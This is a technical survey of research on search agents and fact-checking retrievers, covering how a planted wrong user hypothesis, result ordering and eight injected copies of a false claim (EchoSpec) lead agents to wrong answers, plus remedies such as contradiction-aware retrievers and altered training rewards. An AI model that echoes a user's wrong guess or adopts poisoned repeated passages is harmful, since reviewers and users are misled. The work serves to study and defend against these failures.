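OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, went wrong when writing their queries. With the planted answer, 79% of Luna's queries contained the wrong author's name, compared with 14% without it. Three documents support that author and a search returns at most three, so a query containing the name can return only those documents. Sol never gave the planted answer when it opened contrary evidence.

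Qwen3-Next mostly failed at the next step. Its searches still returned contrary evidence in two-thirds of the worlds, but it opened that evidence much less often. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 usually found and opened a document naming the right author, but in a fifth to almost half of those cases they still gave the planted answer. Longer documents can mislead agents at this stage too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that deep research agents sometimes adopted false conclusions from documents that other models consistently classified as misleading when asked to check them.

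Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, so a wrong hypothesis from the user doesn't have to harm a search. The models didn't achieve this by keeping the planted name out of their queries, since Opus 5 used it in 29% of its queries, up from 16%.

The keyword search probably exaggerates the damage to queries, because it ranks documents that repeat the name higher. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found no such narrowing with a retriever that compares vectors. When they gave the model Qwen3.5 a wrong answer to start from, the first 50 pages it retrieved differed from those of an ordinary run by about 64%, as much as two ordinary runs differed from each other. But they did not test Luna or Sol, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the retriever.

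Following the user also raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points when the user's guess was right. Given that gain and the loss when the guess was wrong, following the user raises average accuracy as long as users are right more than about 59% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, average accuracy rises by nearly 16 points. A developer who measured only average accuracy on ordinary users' questions might therefore miss the problem, while a reviewer testing a false claim would get the full loss.

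The order of the results did affect Opus 5, though. In another experiment, the agent had only three calls, and the first page of results always held the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when the document supporting it appeared above the one supporting the right answer. Across the nine models with reliable results, the effect ranged from 8 to 66 points. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full from the start, order had no detectable effect on any model except Qwen3-Next. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, so it mainly needed to read one more page to avoid the error.

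Fruitless searches can also make an agent less likely to change course. After ten searches along an unproductive line, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive one in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long but neutral history. For most of the other models, the rate fell by between 4 and 17 percentage points. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. A reviewer whose agent is stuck may therefore do better to start a new session without the old notes.

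### Telling the agent to seek disconfirming evidence

Xiao and Yu tried an obvious remedy: they told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. In separate runs, they told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. They tested both instructions on six models, always with the wrong answer planted.

| Model | Seek disconfirming evidence: change in opening it | Seek disconfirming evidence: change in accuracy | Read both sides: change in accuracy |
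|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling Sol to seek disconfirming evidence recovered nearly all of its 42-point loss. For Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next, accuracy and the share of trials in which they opened contrary evidence rose by about the same amount, as one would expect if they had simply not read that evidence before. Telling them to read both sides helped less. That instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen, so an agent whose searches returned only Corvane's name could follow it without finding Vantiel's.

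GLM-5 was already opening the contrary evidence before it received the instruction. With the instruction, it gained 30.1 points while opening hardly any more of that evidence, so the instruction must have changed what it concluded from its reading. A developer who rewarded agents for opening contrary documents would have missed almost all of this improvement.

MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often but became less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show why. The instruction's wording may be partly responsible, because it refers to the agent's own leading hypothesis. An agent that has already settled on Vantiel would look for evidence against Vantiel and find the three documents that name Corvane. An instruction that named the claim under test might avoid this, but Xiao and Yu did not try one.

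The researchers describe these tests as exploratory, and they never tried the instructions when the user's hypothesis was true. The tests therefore don't measure how often the instructions cause false alarms. An agent told to search for evidence against a correct claim might abandon the right answer, or give the reviewer weak objections to check.

A similar instruction did little for models that could not search. Pagadala and colleagues gave models a few passages and told them to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis, then decide whether the evidence supported it, contradicted it or left it open. Qwen3.5 answered 33 of 72 questions correctly with or without this instruction. Nemotron's correct answers fell from 31 to 29, but it also gave fewer wrong answers and declined to answer more often. Half of the passages did not contain the answer, so declining was often the better response.

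Caulfield's *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers* describes a version for everyday fact-checking with Claude. On request, the model runs another round of searches for a source that conflicts with the majority view, one that supports it and one that gives a completely different answer. It then has to report what changed, or state that the round mostly repeated earlier findings. In one case, Claude concluded after the first round that the snow in *The Wizard of Oz* was almost certainly asbestos, then found evidence in the second that the snow may have been crushed gypsum. Caulfield ran about 200 of his favourite prompts and liked the results, but he gives no accuracy figures.

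Caulfield also suggests watching how the evidence on each side changes as the search continues. If good evidence for a claim keeps turning up while evidence against it becomes scarcer and poorer, that is a reason to stop. This is sensible for a person who varies the searches, but it would have failed with Luna, because Luna kept using the planted name, which made the right answer look scarce.

### Giving each rival its own search

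A reviewer might go further and tell the agent to assume that the claim is false. If the claim is true, the reviewer has given the agent a wrong hypothesis to start from. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, measured the effect of a bad starting point on an agent built on GPT-4o. Evidence the agent gathered later overturned 31.7% of the conclusions it had accepted along the way when it started from the belief they gave it by default, and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible of five rival beliefs.

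They then added a check before the agent accepts a conclusion. A language model estimates how far accepting the conclusion would narrow the remaining possibilities, how much contrary evidence it would mean ignoring, and how hard it would be to undo. A program blocks the risky conclusions, and the agent keeps searching. This cut the 46.4% to 20.2% and added 14% to the running time. Under this measure, a conclusion counts as overturned only if the agent later finds evidence against it, so an agent that never looked for such evidence would get a perfect score.

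*Inductive Logic* recommended comparing a claim with named rivals, and a search agent can do this by running a separate search for each rival. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first checked where agents' failed searches went wrong. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, about 78% of the failures began while the agent was still choosing a direction. On GAIA, a more general test, around 6% began at that stage, and more came when the agent combined its findings.

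One method has a model propose up to five hypotheses and run a short, separate search for each. The searches don't share results, so an early finding for one hypothesis doesn't steer the rest. Each search returns evidence for and against its hypothesis, and another step compares the results. If they don't settle the question, the model proposes new hypotheses and searches again.

On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised the accuracy of one Qwen model from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3%. All scores on this test are multiples of one-sixtieth, so the difference between 58.3% and 60.0% is probably a single question. The clearer advantage is that the separate searches used 29% fewer calls than five full ones. *FALCA* (2026) instead describes a separate "falsifier" that looks for evidence against the agent's current answer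 and suggests where to search next.

### Putting the evidence in front of the agent

Pagadala and colleagues tested how a search agent performs when part of the search is done for it. They used questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and a collection of about 100,000 documents. In half of the runs, they added the model's own wrong answer to the conversation as a tentative guess. Then they either placed the right page at the top of the first search results or put the decisive passages in the conversation. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with unaided search, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

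| Help given | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Right page placed first | +22.0 (6 to 38) | +10.0 (−4 to 25) |
| Decisive passages delivered | +57.1 (43 to 70) | +26.0 (10 to 42) |

The intervals are wide because there were only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Still, putting the right page at the top of the list left much of the problem unsolved. The agents opened a source with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of those runs.

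When the decisive passages were in the conversation from the start, Nemotron didn't need to search, but it often did anyway. In 19 of 51 runs, it used all 20 rounds and returned no answer. Of the 26 answers the scoring program could read, 21 were correct. A reviewer could easily mistake a missing answer for a null result, so a search assistant should report separately that it ran out of rounds.

In a larger comparison, the researchers raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20 and tested each of the two agents on 100 questions. When the conversation contained the wrong answer, average recall of the right documents rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6. That interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but better retrieval also did little for the small patent agent.

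A wrong answer in the conversation can lower a model's accuracy even without a search. The researchers gave four models passages containing the right answer, with and without a confident statement of the wrong one. The statement lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points but changed the others' by 2 points or less. When the user instead insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and OpenAI's gpt-oss lost 12.6. When gpt-oss stopped giving the correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

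The effect was stronger when the passages did not settle the question. Google's model Gemma declined to answer 383 questions after reading passages that were on the topic but did not contain the answer. When the conversation also included a confident wrong answer, Gemma read the same passages and repeated that answer for 160 of those questions. In a review, this error would make a failed search look like support for the claim being tested.

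### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

The questions so far each have one right answer, but the evidence on a statistical claim is usually mixed. An agent that reads mostly one side can mislead the reader even if it cites every source accurately. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to audit this in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. They fix a pool of documents in advance and score each one from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). In a balanced search, the documents the agent reads should have an average score close to the pool's.

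Suppose the pool holds four supporting documents, scored +1 each, and six opposing documents, scored −1 each. The average score is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, slightly against the claim. An agent opens three supporting documents and one opposing document, which average (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. Its report favours the claim, although most documents in the pool oppose it.

The correction works much like the weighting in an opinion poll that reached too many pensioners. Suppose that, at each step, the agent had a 75% chance of opening a supporting document. Spread over four documents, that is 18.75% each, while the six opposing documents had about 4.2% each. An even-handed choice would give every document 10%. Dividing 10% by each document's actual chance gives a weight of 0.533 for a supporting document and 2.4 for an opposing one, and the corrected average is

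$$\frac{3 \times 0.533 - 1 \times 2.4}{4} = -0.2$$

The corrected figure in this example is exactly right because the agent opened a typical mix of supporting and opposing documents. If it had happened to open four supporting documents, the corrected figure would be +0.53, and with two of each it would be −0.93. The errors cancel out over many searches, but a reviewer usually has only one search to judge from.

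To steady the estimate, the researchers have a program predict every document's score before the search begins. They use the weights only to correct the program's errors on documents the agent opened, and in their main tests they apply about half of that correction. Another weight accounts for the chance that the agent would have stopped earlier.

The method needs a known pool of documents, some chance of selecting each one, and a record of those chances. Ordinary search agents don't keep this record, so the researchers replaced the search tool of a public agent, Open Deep Research, with one that drew documents at random with known probabilities. If the agent could never have reached some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single figure. With two unreachable documents out of ten, the range would be 0.4 wide.

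The modified agent ran on 36 debatable claims, with either the supporting or the opposing documents ranked first. By the fourth search, the ranking had changed the agent's queries in 64% of the paired runs. The table shows the results after two documents.

| Estimate | Average error | Change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.240 | 0 |
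| Predictions with the correction | 0.229 | 0.075 |

The correction cut the error by 60%, but the predictions alone, which used nothing the agent had read, cut it by nearly as much. On 200 questions from medical reviews, the correction added more to the predictions. The error was 0.257 with predictions alone, 0.174 with the average of the documents read and 0.158 with the corrected estimate. In searches of up to ten rounds on the debatable claims, a much simpler method had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for the correction. It moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the typical average for other claims.

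The probability weights seem to help mainly by reducing sensitivity to document order. In 28 comparisons with a simpler method tuned to have the same error, the correction was less sensitive to order in 10 and more sensitive in none. With the two methods matched on sensitivity instead, the correction had a smaller error in 3 comparisons and a larger one in 10.

Even a perfect correction recovers only the average of the document pool. These tests count each document equally, so five rewrites of one press release would count as five pieces of evidence. *EchoSpec* shows that such copies can mislead search agents too. The average is also the wrong figure for a claim that something does not exist or never happened, because a single genuine document can refute such a claim.

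The audit therefore suits statistical claims about a fixed collection, such as the records a review team has already retrieved. The team could list the whole pool, which nobody can do for the open web, and could have its search assistant log the selection probabilities.

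## Retrieving passages that contradict a claim

An agent can only read what its retriever returns, and common retrievers barely distinguish a document that supports a claim from one that contradicts it. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives the example of the claim "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010." One stored passage gives the figure as 1,400, and another restates the claim as "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200." A reviewer testing the claim needs the first passage, but a retriever may well rank the second just as high.

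### Why opposites score alike

A retriever that compares vectors, often called a *dense* retriever, usually scores two texts by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose each sentence had only four numbers, three for the town, its residents and the year, and one for the count. The claim might be (5, 5, 5, 1) and the contradiction (5, 5, 5, 2). The restatement uses different words, so it might be (5, 4, 6, 1). The claim's similarity to the contradiction is then 0.994, and its similarity to the restatement is 0.987. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such tidy meanings. But most of what a sentence conveys is its subject, and a contradiction shares that. Adding the word "not" to a sentence also leaves its subject unchanged.

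Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, measured this with a benchmark called CoverageBench-Negate. They started from existing search topics, each with a list of facts that a good answer should cover and documents that support them. A language model wrote the opposite of each fact, found the passage in a document that supported the original, and rewrote only that passage. For example, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection to say that it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

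The researchers scored both documents in each pair against the search topic. The table shows how often the original scored higher; chance would give 50%. Word matching uses BM25, a standard formula, and Qwen3 and Jina are dense retrievers.

| Share of the document changed | Word matching | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 83.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Over 25% | 61.4% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| All pairs | 68.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% |

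Word matching separated the pairs much better, especially when the edit was tiny. It doesn't account for negation either, so the probable reason is that many edits removed a word that the topic contained. This can work against a reviewer, because a word-matching retriever given the query "1,200 residents" will tend to rank a document containing "1,200" above one containing "1,400". The dense retrievers score both documents almost equally, which is less harmful because both stay in the results, but someone then has to work out which one contradicts the claim.

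The benchmark is somewhat noisy. Two people checked 120 pairs; one judged that the edited document no longer supported the original fact in 58% of the pairs, and the other in 88%. Each retriever's figures also cover only the pairs in which both documents appeared in its top 1,000 results, so the three columns describe different sets of pairs.

### Training a retriever on contradictions

A language model that reads the claim and a passage together can judge whether they conflict, but it has to do this for every passage. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *SparseCL* that such a model took at least 200 times as long as comparing stored vectors. They wanted to score contradiction using the vectors alone.

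They argued that cosine similarity can't be that score. The claim and its restatement both contradict the 1,400 passage, so both would have to lie close to it, and therefore close to each other. The restatement would then score about as high as the contradiction. The argument isn't quite a proof, because the contradiction could lie midway between the claim and the restatement, but that becomes harder as a collection gains more restatements and contradictions. Training with cosine similarity also didn't help on Xu and colleagues' two benchmarks of factual passages.

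Their method, SparseCL, keeps the ordinary vectors and trains a second set. Each training example contains a passage, a contradiction of it and a paraphrase. Training raises the contradiction's score and lowers the scores of the paraphrase and of unrelated passages. The score measures how concentrated the difference $x$ between two vectors is:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

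Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ is the length of $x$. In the town example, the claim and the contradiction differ by (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives $H = 1$. The claim and the restatement differ by (0, 1, −1, 0), which gives $H = 0.59$. The final score is the cosine similarity plus a multiple of $H$. The cosine term favors passages on the same subject, and $H$ favors those that differ in one specific respect.

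Xu and colleagues tested SparseCL on passages that GPT-4 had rewritten into paraphrases and contradictions, using a ranking score that reaches 1 when all the correct passages come first. SparseCL raised one standard retriever's score from 0.60 to 0.91 on one collection and to 0.97 on another. On human-written debate arguments, where the counter-argument is often already the most similar text, the score rose only from 0.66 to 0.70. But when they increased the number of paraphrases of each argument in the debate collection from one to three, a cosine-only retriever's score fell from 0.47 to 0.23, while SparseCL's stayed at about 0.62. This matters to a reviewer because a popular false claim may be restated hundreds of times.

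Banerjee and Usbeck later found that much of the improvement on these benchmarks depended little on comparing passages. They replaced the learned part of every query with the average over all queries, so this part of the score no longer depended on the claim. SparseCL still kept 28% to 79% of its gain over cosine similarity, depending on the benchmark, and their own method, MOLDCAST, kept 79% to 95%. GPT-4's contradictions are often recognizable without seeing the claim. For example, it contradicted a description of ice hockey by saying that the players kick a soft leather ball across a grass field. The ability to spot such passages does not help a reviewer search documents written by people.

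MOLDCAST describes each passage by a number of *slots*. In each slot, the passage has a commitment between 0 and 1, for whether it says anything there, and a value, for what it says. Write $s_i$ and $t_i$ for the commitments of the query and the document in slot $i$, and $u_i$ and $w_i$ for their values. The "clash" between the two texts, averaged over $n$ slots, is

$$\text{clash} = \frac{s_1 t_1 \|u_1 - w_1\|^2 + \dots + s_n t_n \|u_n - w_n\|^2}{n}$$

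Suppose there is one slot, all the passages fully commit to it, and its values are (0.9, 0.1) for the claim, (0.9, 0.2) for the restatement and (0.1, 0.8) for the contradiction. The claim's clash with the restatement is 0.01, and its clash with the contradiction is 1.13. The score adds a multiple of this clash to the cosine similarity.

The squared distance in each slot also expands into $\|u\|^2 + \|w\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot w$. Each term is a product of values known from the query and values known from the document, so the whole score is a single inner product of two longer vectors, which standard search software can compute for an entire collection. SparseCL's score can't be written this way, so SparseCL has to retrieve the 1,000 most similar passages first and then rerank them. MOLDCAST also stores 40% fewer numbers per passage.

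To remove the shortcut, Banerjee and Usbeck built a benchmark from real Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. If an editor changed 1,200 to 1,400, the collection includes both versions, and a paraphrase of each becomes a query. Each version is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to the other, so a method that favors a certain style can't get both right. The table shows how often each method ranked the contradiction above the version that agreed with the query.

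| Method | Contradiction ranked higher | With the average query | Numbers stored per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.2% | – | 768 |
| SparseCL | 12.1% | 1.4% | 1,536 |
| MOLDCAST | 39.9% | 12.5% | 928 |

MOLDCAST is clearly better here, but it still puts the agreeing sentence first in 60% of cases. It also seems to have learned something narrow. About 61% of the test queries involve a changed number, and only 1% involve an added or removed negation. When the researchers examined the slots, they found that the values mostly identified which numbers a sentence mentioned, regardless of size, so 6 clashed with 7 as much as with 90. A passage giving the town's population as 1,201 would therefore look as damaging to the claim as one giving 9,000, which would cause many false alarms on statistical claims.

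Neither team tested the more obvious alternative of retrieving a few hundred similar passages and having a strong language model read each one alongside the claim. This would take too much computation for millions of passages, but only a modest amount for a reviewer with one claim and a shortlist. A contradiction retriever would then be useful mainly when so many passages restate the claim that the contradicting passage doesn't make the shortlist.

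### Searching again with a draft answer

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) changes the queries rather than the retriever. It answers a question from an initial web search, then tests that draft answer by searching again with the original question and with the question plus the draft answer. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches with the draft answer alone. The model then decides whether to keep or revise its answer. A program blocks revisions that are in the wrong form or that share no key word or number with the evidence the model cites.

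The system first answered that Collin Roesler won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. Its second round of searches found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud, and it corrected its answer.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. With Claude, the second round spoiled only 8 correct answers, but it fixed just 180 of the roughly 1,570 that were not correct, or about one in nine. The second round adds two or three searches and one model call per question.

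The system replaced correct answers with wrong ones when it retrieved passages about a related fact. It had correctly said that President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed appointed a chief justice of India, then changed its answer to Indira Gandhi because a passage named her government as the force behind the appointment. It also replaced the correct founding year of a Colombian town, 1920, with the date in 1958 when the town became a municipality. A reviewer would likewise find documents that appear to contradict a claim but answer a slightly different question.

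Searching with the draft answer may not have caused the improvement. On 300 questions from another test, HotpotQA, repeating only the original question in the second round gave exactly the same accuracy as the full system. Those searches drew on a small set of paragraphs supplied with each question, so there was little left for a new query to retrieve. Huang and Deng did not run the comparison on the open web, where it would have been more informative. The system also never searches specifically for contrary evidence in the second round. As GPT-5.6 Luna's searches showed, including a wrong answer in the query can retrieve more of the documents that support it.

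### Undermining a claim without contradicting it

All these methods assume that a passage contradicting the claim exists. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines how professional fact-checkers work when there is no such passage. One false claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before anyone checked it, no document would have said that making the vaccine does not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write that. The fact-checkers instead identified the claim's assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and showed that it was false.

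Glockner and colleagues took 100 false or mostly false claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that turned on things like doctored images or scam websites. They sorted the other 75 by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them:

| Main strategy | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that directly contradicts the claim | 20 |
| Evidence that the claimant's source or reasoning doesn't support it | 35 |
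| Evidence that the source isn't credible, such as a satire site | 14 |
| No trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the refutation depended on knowing where the claim came from. For example, fact-checkers could not use official statistics to refute a claim about illiteracy among Moroccan women because no comparable statistics existed. Instead, they refuted it by tracing its figures to a ten-year-old report.

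The figure of 1,200 for the town's population could be wrong in similar ways. It might come from a 2004 forecast, or from a count that covered only adults. Neither document is worded as a contradiction of the claim, and the forecast even contains the same number, so a contradiction retriever is unlikely to rank either one high. The forecast also isn't evidence against the claim unless the reviewer knows that the claimant relied on it. The search therefore has to start by finding out where the figure came from.

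Indirect evidence is often weaker, too. Suppose a newspaper report had raised the reviewer's confidence in the figure from 50% to 90%. If the reviewer then learns that the newspaper copied the old forecast, that confidence should fall back to around 50%, whereas a reliable census count of 1,400 would bring it close to zero. A claim may still be true after its source is discredited, so a search assistant should report evidence against a source separately from evidence against the claim.

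Glockner and colleagues also found that the data used to develop fact-checking systems hid this problem. Once a fact-checker publishes an article, a later web search will find direct counter-evidence. In MultiFC, a large collection of claims with search results, an automatic check found such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. A model trained on its PolitiFact claims gave the right verdict for 59% of those with leaked evidence and 26% of the others. Scores on such data are a poor guide to how a tool would do on a claim nobody has checked yet.

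*Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking* (Sriram, Xu et al., 2024) trained a retriever to find evidence that bears on a claim indirectly. For example, to check whether an antibody treatment contained human fetal tissue, it should find a passage on how scientists developed the drug using mice. The training data came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that people had broken down into questions with answers from the web. GPT-4 judged which documents helped to answer each question, and the researchers added documents that led GPT-4 to the known answer. On 200 test questions, the share of correct verdicts rose from 54% to 60%. Training only on the documents that human annotators had cited gave 53%, perhaps because they had not cited many useful documents, which were then counted as wrong.

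*Checking Fact with Better Retrieval* (Hua, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a retriever with a changing supply of misleading passages that resemble the claim but don't help settle it. On a standard set of Wikipedia claims, this ranked the evidence higher, but the first 100 results contained slightly less of it than the best earlier method's did.

Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, had models write summaries of a publisher's reliability and bias, and found that the summaries helped both people and other models. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts the evidence from published fact-checks so that it can be used against new versions of the same claim. This is useful because false claims tend to recur, but it doesn't help with new claims. Most of the 75 refutations depended on establishing what the claimant actually relied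 on, and none of these four projects automates that step.

### Where fact-checking errors arise

Better retrieval helps only if the system uses what it finds. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the known evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the claims were about facts in Wikipedia, and 100 were real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The system retrieved passages and passed at most eight of them to the model, which judged the claim. A program then changed the verdict to "not enough information" if it broke any of a few rules.

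The researchers ran the system on small collections of the known evidence, then on full collections of millions of passages. The table shows the errors it made using a single search on the 228 claims that had known evidence.

| What went wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
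| Evidence retrieved but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had the evidence, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Nearly all the errors came after retrieval when evidence was easy to find, but most came during retrieval in the full collections. The 20 in the last row of the table may include cases where the judge saw the right web page but not the right passage, because the researchers could match AVeriTeC evidence only by page.

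They tested *search control*, the choice of what to ask next and when to stop, by comparing the single search with more elaborate procedures. In the full collections, a search agent that chose its own steps made eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search, but gave the judge complete evidence less often. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent's accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1. A simpler procedure, which asked the model whether anything was missing before searching again, gained one to four points in one run and showed no clear gain in another. A stronger model might control its searches better, so these results are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026.

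Some errors after retrieval were simple faults in the system. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the judge found the sentence that refuted it and reasoned correctly, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule for catching such mismatches then changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant to double-check claims about what somebody had said, also fired on a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb. That rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which had been right.

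In the small collections, 33 claims received a verdict of "not enough information" even though the judge had complete evidence for a definite verdict. The rules caused 18 of these and the judge caused 15. In four of the 15, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge treated this as irrelevant to whether the event had happened. Professional fact-checkers treat such an origin as a refutation. The judge's answer is logically defensible, since discrediting a source removes support for a claim without showing that it is false. A reviewer would still want to know the claim's origin, which an assistant that reports only a verdict would leave out.

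The full collections also led the system to make the opposite error. Of the Wikipedia claims, 65 were labelled "not enough information". The system gave that answer for 49 of them with the small collections, many of which held nothing on the subject, but for only 14 with all of Wikipedia. Almost all of its errors were definite verdicts based on passages about the right subject. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified, so wrong labels may account for some of the errors. If the labels are right, the larger collection gave this judge more chances to reach an unjustified verdict.

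## Training search agents to look beyond the first answer

Most search agents learn by practising on questions with short, known answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes what has become the standard method. The model writes some reasoning and then a query. A program runs the query and adds the top three passages to the text, and the model continues until it gives a final answer or runs out of turns. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. On seven sets of questions, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way did 41% better, in relative terms, than the same model using a search engine in simpler ways. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains an agent from final outcomes alone.

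The prompt in this recipe lets the model search any number of times but doesn't offer "not found" as an answer. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, "not found" would earn no more than a wrong answer. In a clean copy of Wikipedia, the first passage that states an answer is usually right, so an agent that stops there earns as much as one that also checks the source.

### Eight copies of a false claim

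*EchoSpec* tested what happens when the first passage is wrong and many other pages repeat the error. One question was when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and the article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. The researchers left both articles in place and added eight short, differently worded passages that gave the year as 1890 without support. The Search-R1 agent searched once, retrieved three of these passages and answered 1890.

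The researchers did this for 1,114 questions, letting agents search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times per question. Of the questions an agent had answered correctly before the change, one copy switched 29% to 48% to the false answer, and eight copies switched 58% to 66%. A model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with seven billion.

The table shows how three versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went wrong. "Reached" means the agent's searches returned the primary evidence, the passage that settles the question. The figures again cover only questions each version had answered correctly before.

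| Training | Reached, one copy | Reached, eight copies | False answer after reaching it, eight copies | False answer after missing it, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 20% | 31% | 70% |
| Standard recipe | 72% | 31% | 34% | 82% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 65% | 22% | 25% | 85% |

Copies of a false claim harmed the agents mainly by filling the search results and leading them to stop searching early. Copies of a true claim also made agents stop sooner, but raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. Stopping at a repeated answer therefore helps when repeated claims are usually true, so the habit is hard to train away with ordinary questions.

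Standard training made the agent better at reaching the primary evidence, yet it gave the false answer slightly more often overall. This was probably because it had stopped abstaining, so when it missed the evidence, it answered with the repeated claim. In a separate test, the researchers deleted the evidence and told the model that it could abstain. The untrained model abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of standard training, it abstained on between 3% and 14% across three runs.

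However, much of the caution the model lost was indiscriminate. Every model in that test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. The untrained model therefore abstained on well over a third of the questions it could have answered.

### Changing the documents and the reward

The researchers' remedy is to practise on altered document collections in which the right response is known. Applied to the question about Hearst, the alterations would be:

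| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the passage in the Hearst article | 1887 |
| Add copies of an unsupported claim that the year was 1890 | 1887 |
| Add copies of the same claim with 1887 in place of 1890 | 1887 |
| Edit the Hearst article to give 1890 | 1890 |
| Hide the passages that give the answer | Abstain |

The true and false copies differ only in the answer, so an agent can't learn to recognize the false ones by their style or number and has to find the article instead.

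Training has two stages. First, a 32-billion-parameter model searches the altered collections with a hint that names the articles it needs, in order. The researchers keep only the successful attempts in which each query followed from something the model had already read. They then remove the hint and train the smaller model to imitate these searches. This stage is necessary because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, and untrained models rarely search past the copies.

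The second stage is reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the agent retrieved the primary evidence and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining earns 1 when the evidence has been deleted and 0 when it hasn't. A wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.1. The agent also gets up to 0.45 for retrieving the primary evidence and the articles that lead to it, whatever it answers.

The penalty determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Suppose it has the primary evidence and a probability $p$ of being right. With a penalty of $\lambda$, answering earns more than abstaining on average if

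$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure. Without the primary evidence, a correct answer earns only 0.25, and the threshold rises to 29%. Both figures assume that the question has an answer, so an agent that suspects the evidence is missing should be more careful. Both thresholds are far too low for a reviewer about to accuse somebody of making a false claim. A threshold of 90% would need a penalty of $\lambda = 9$.

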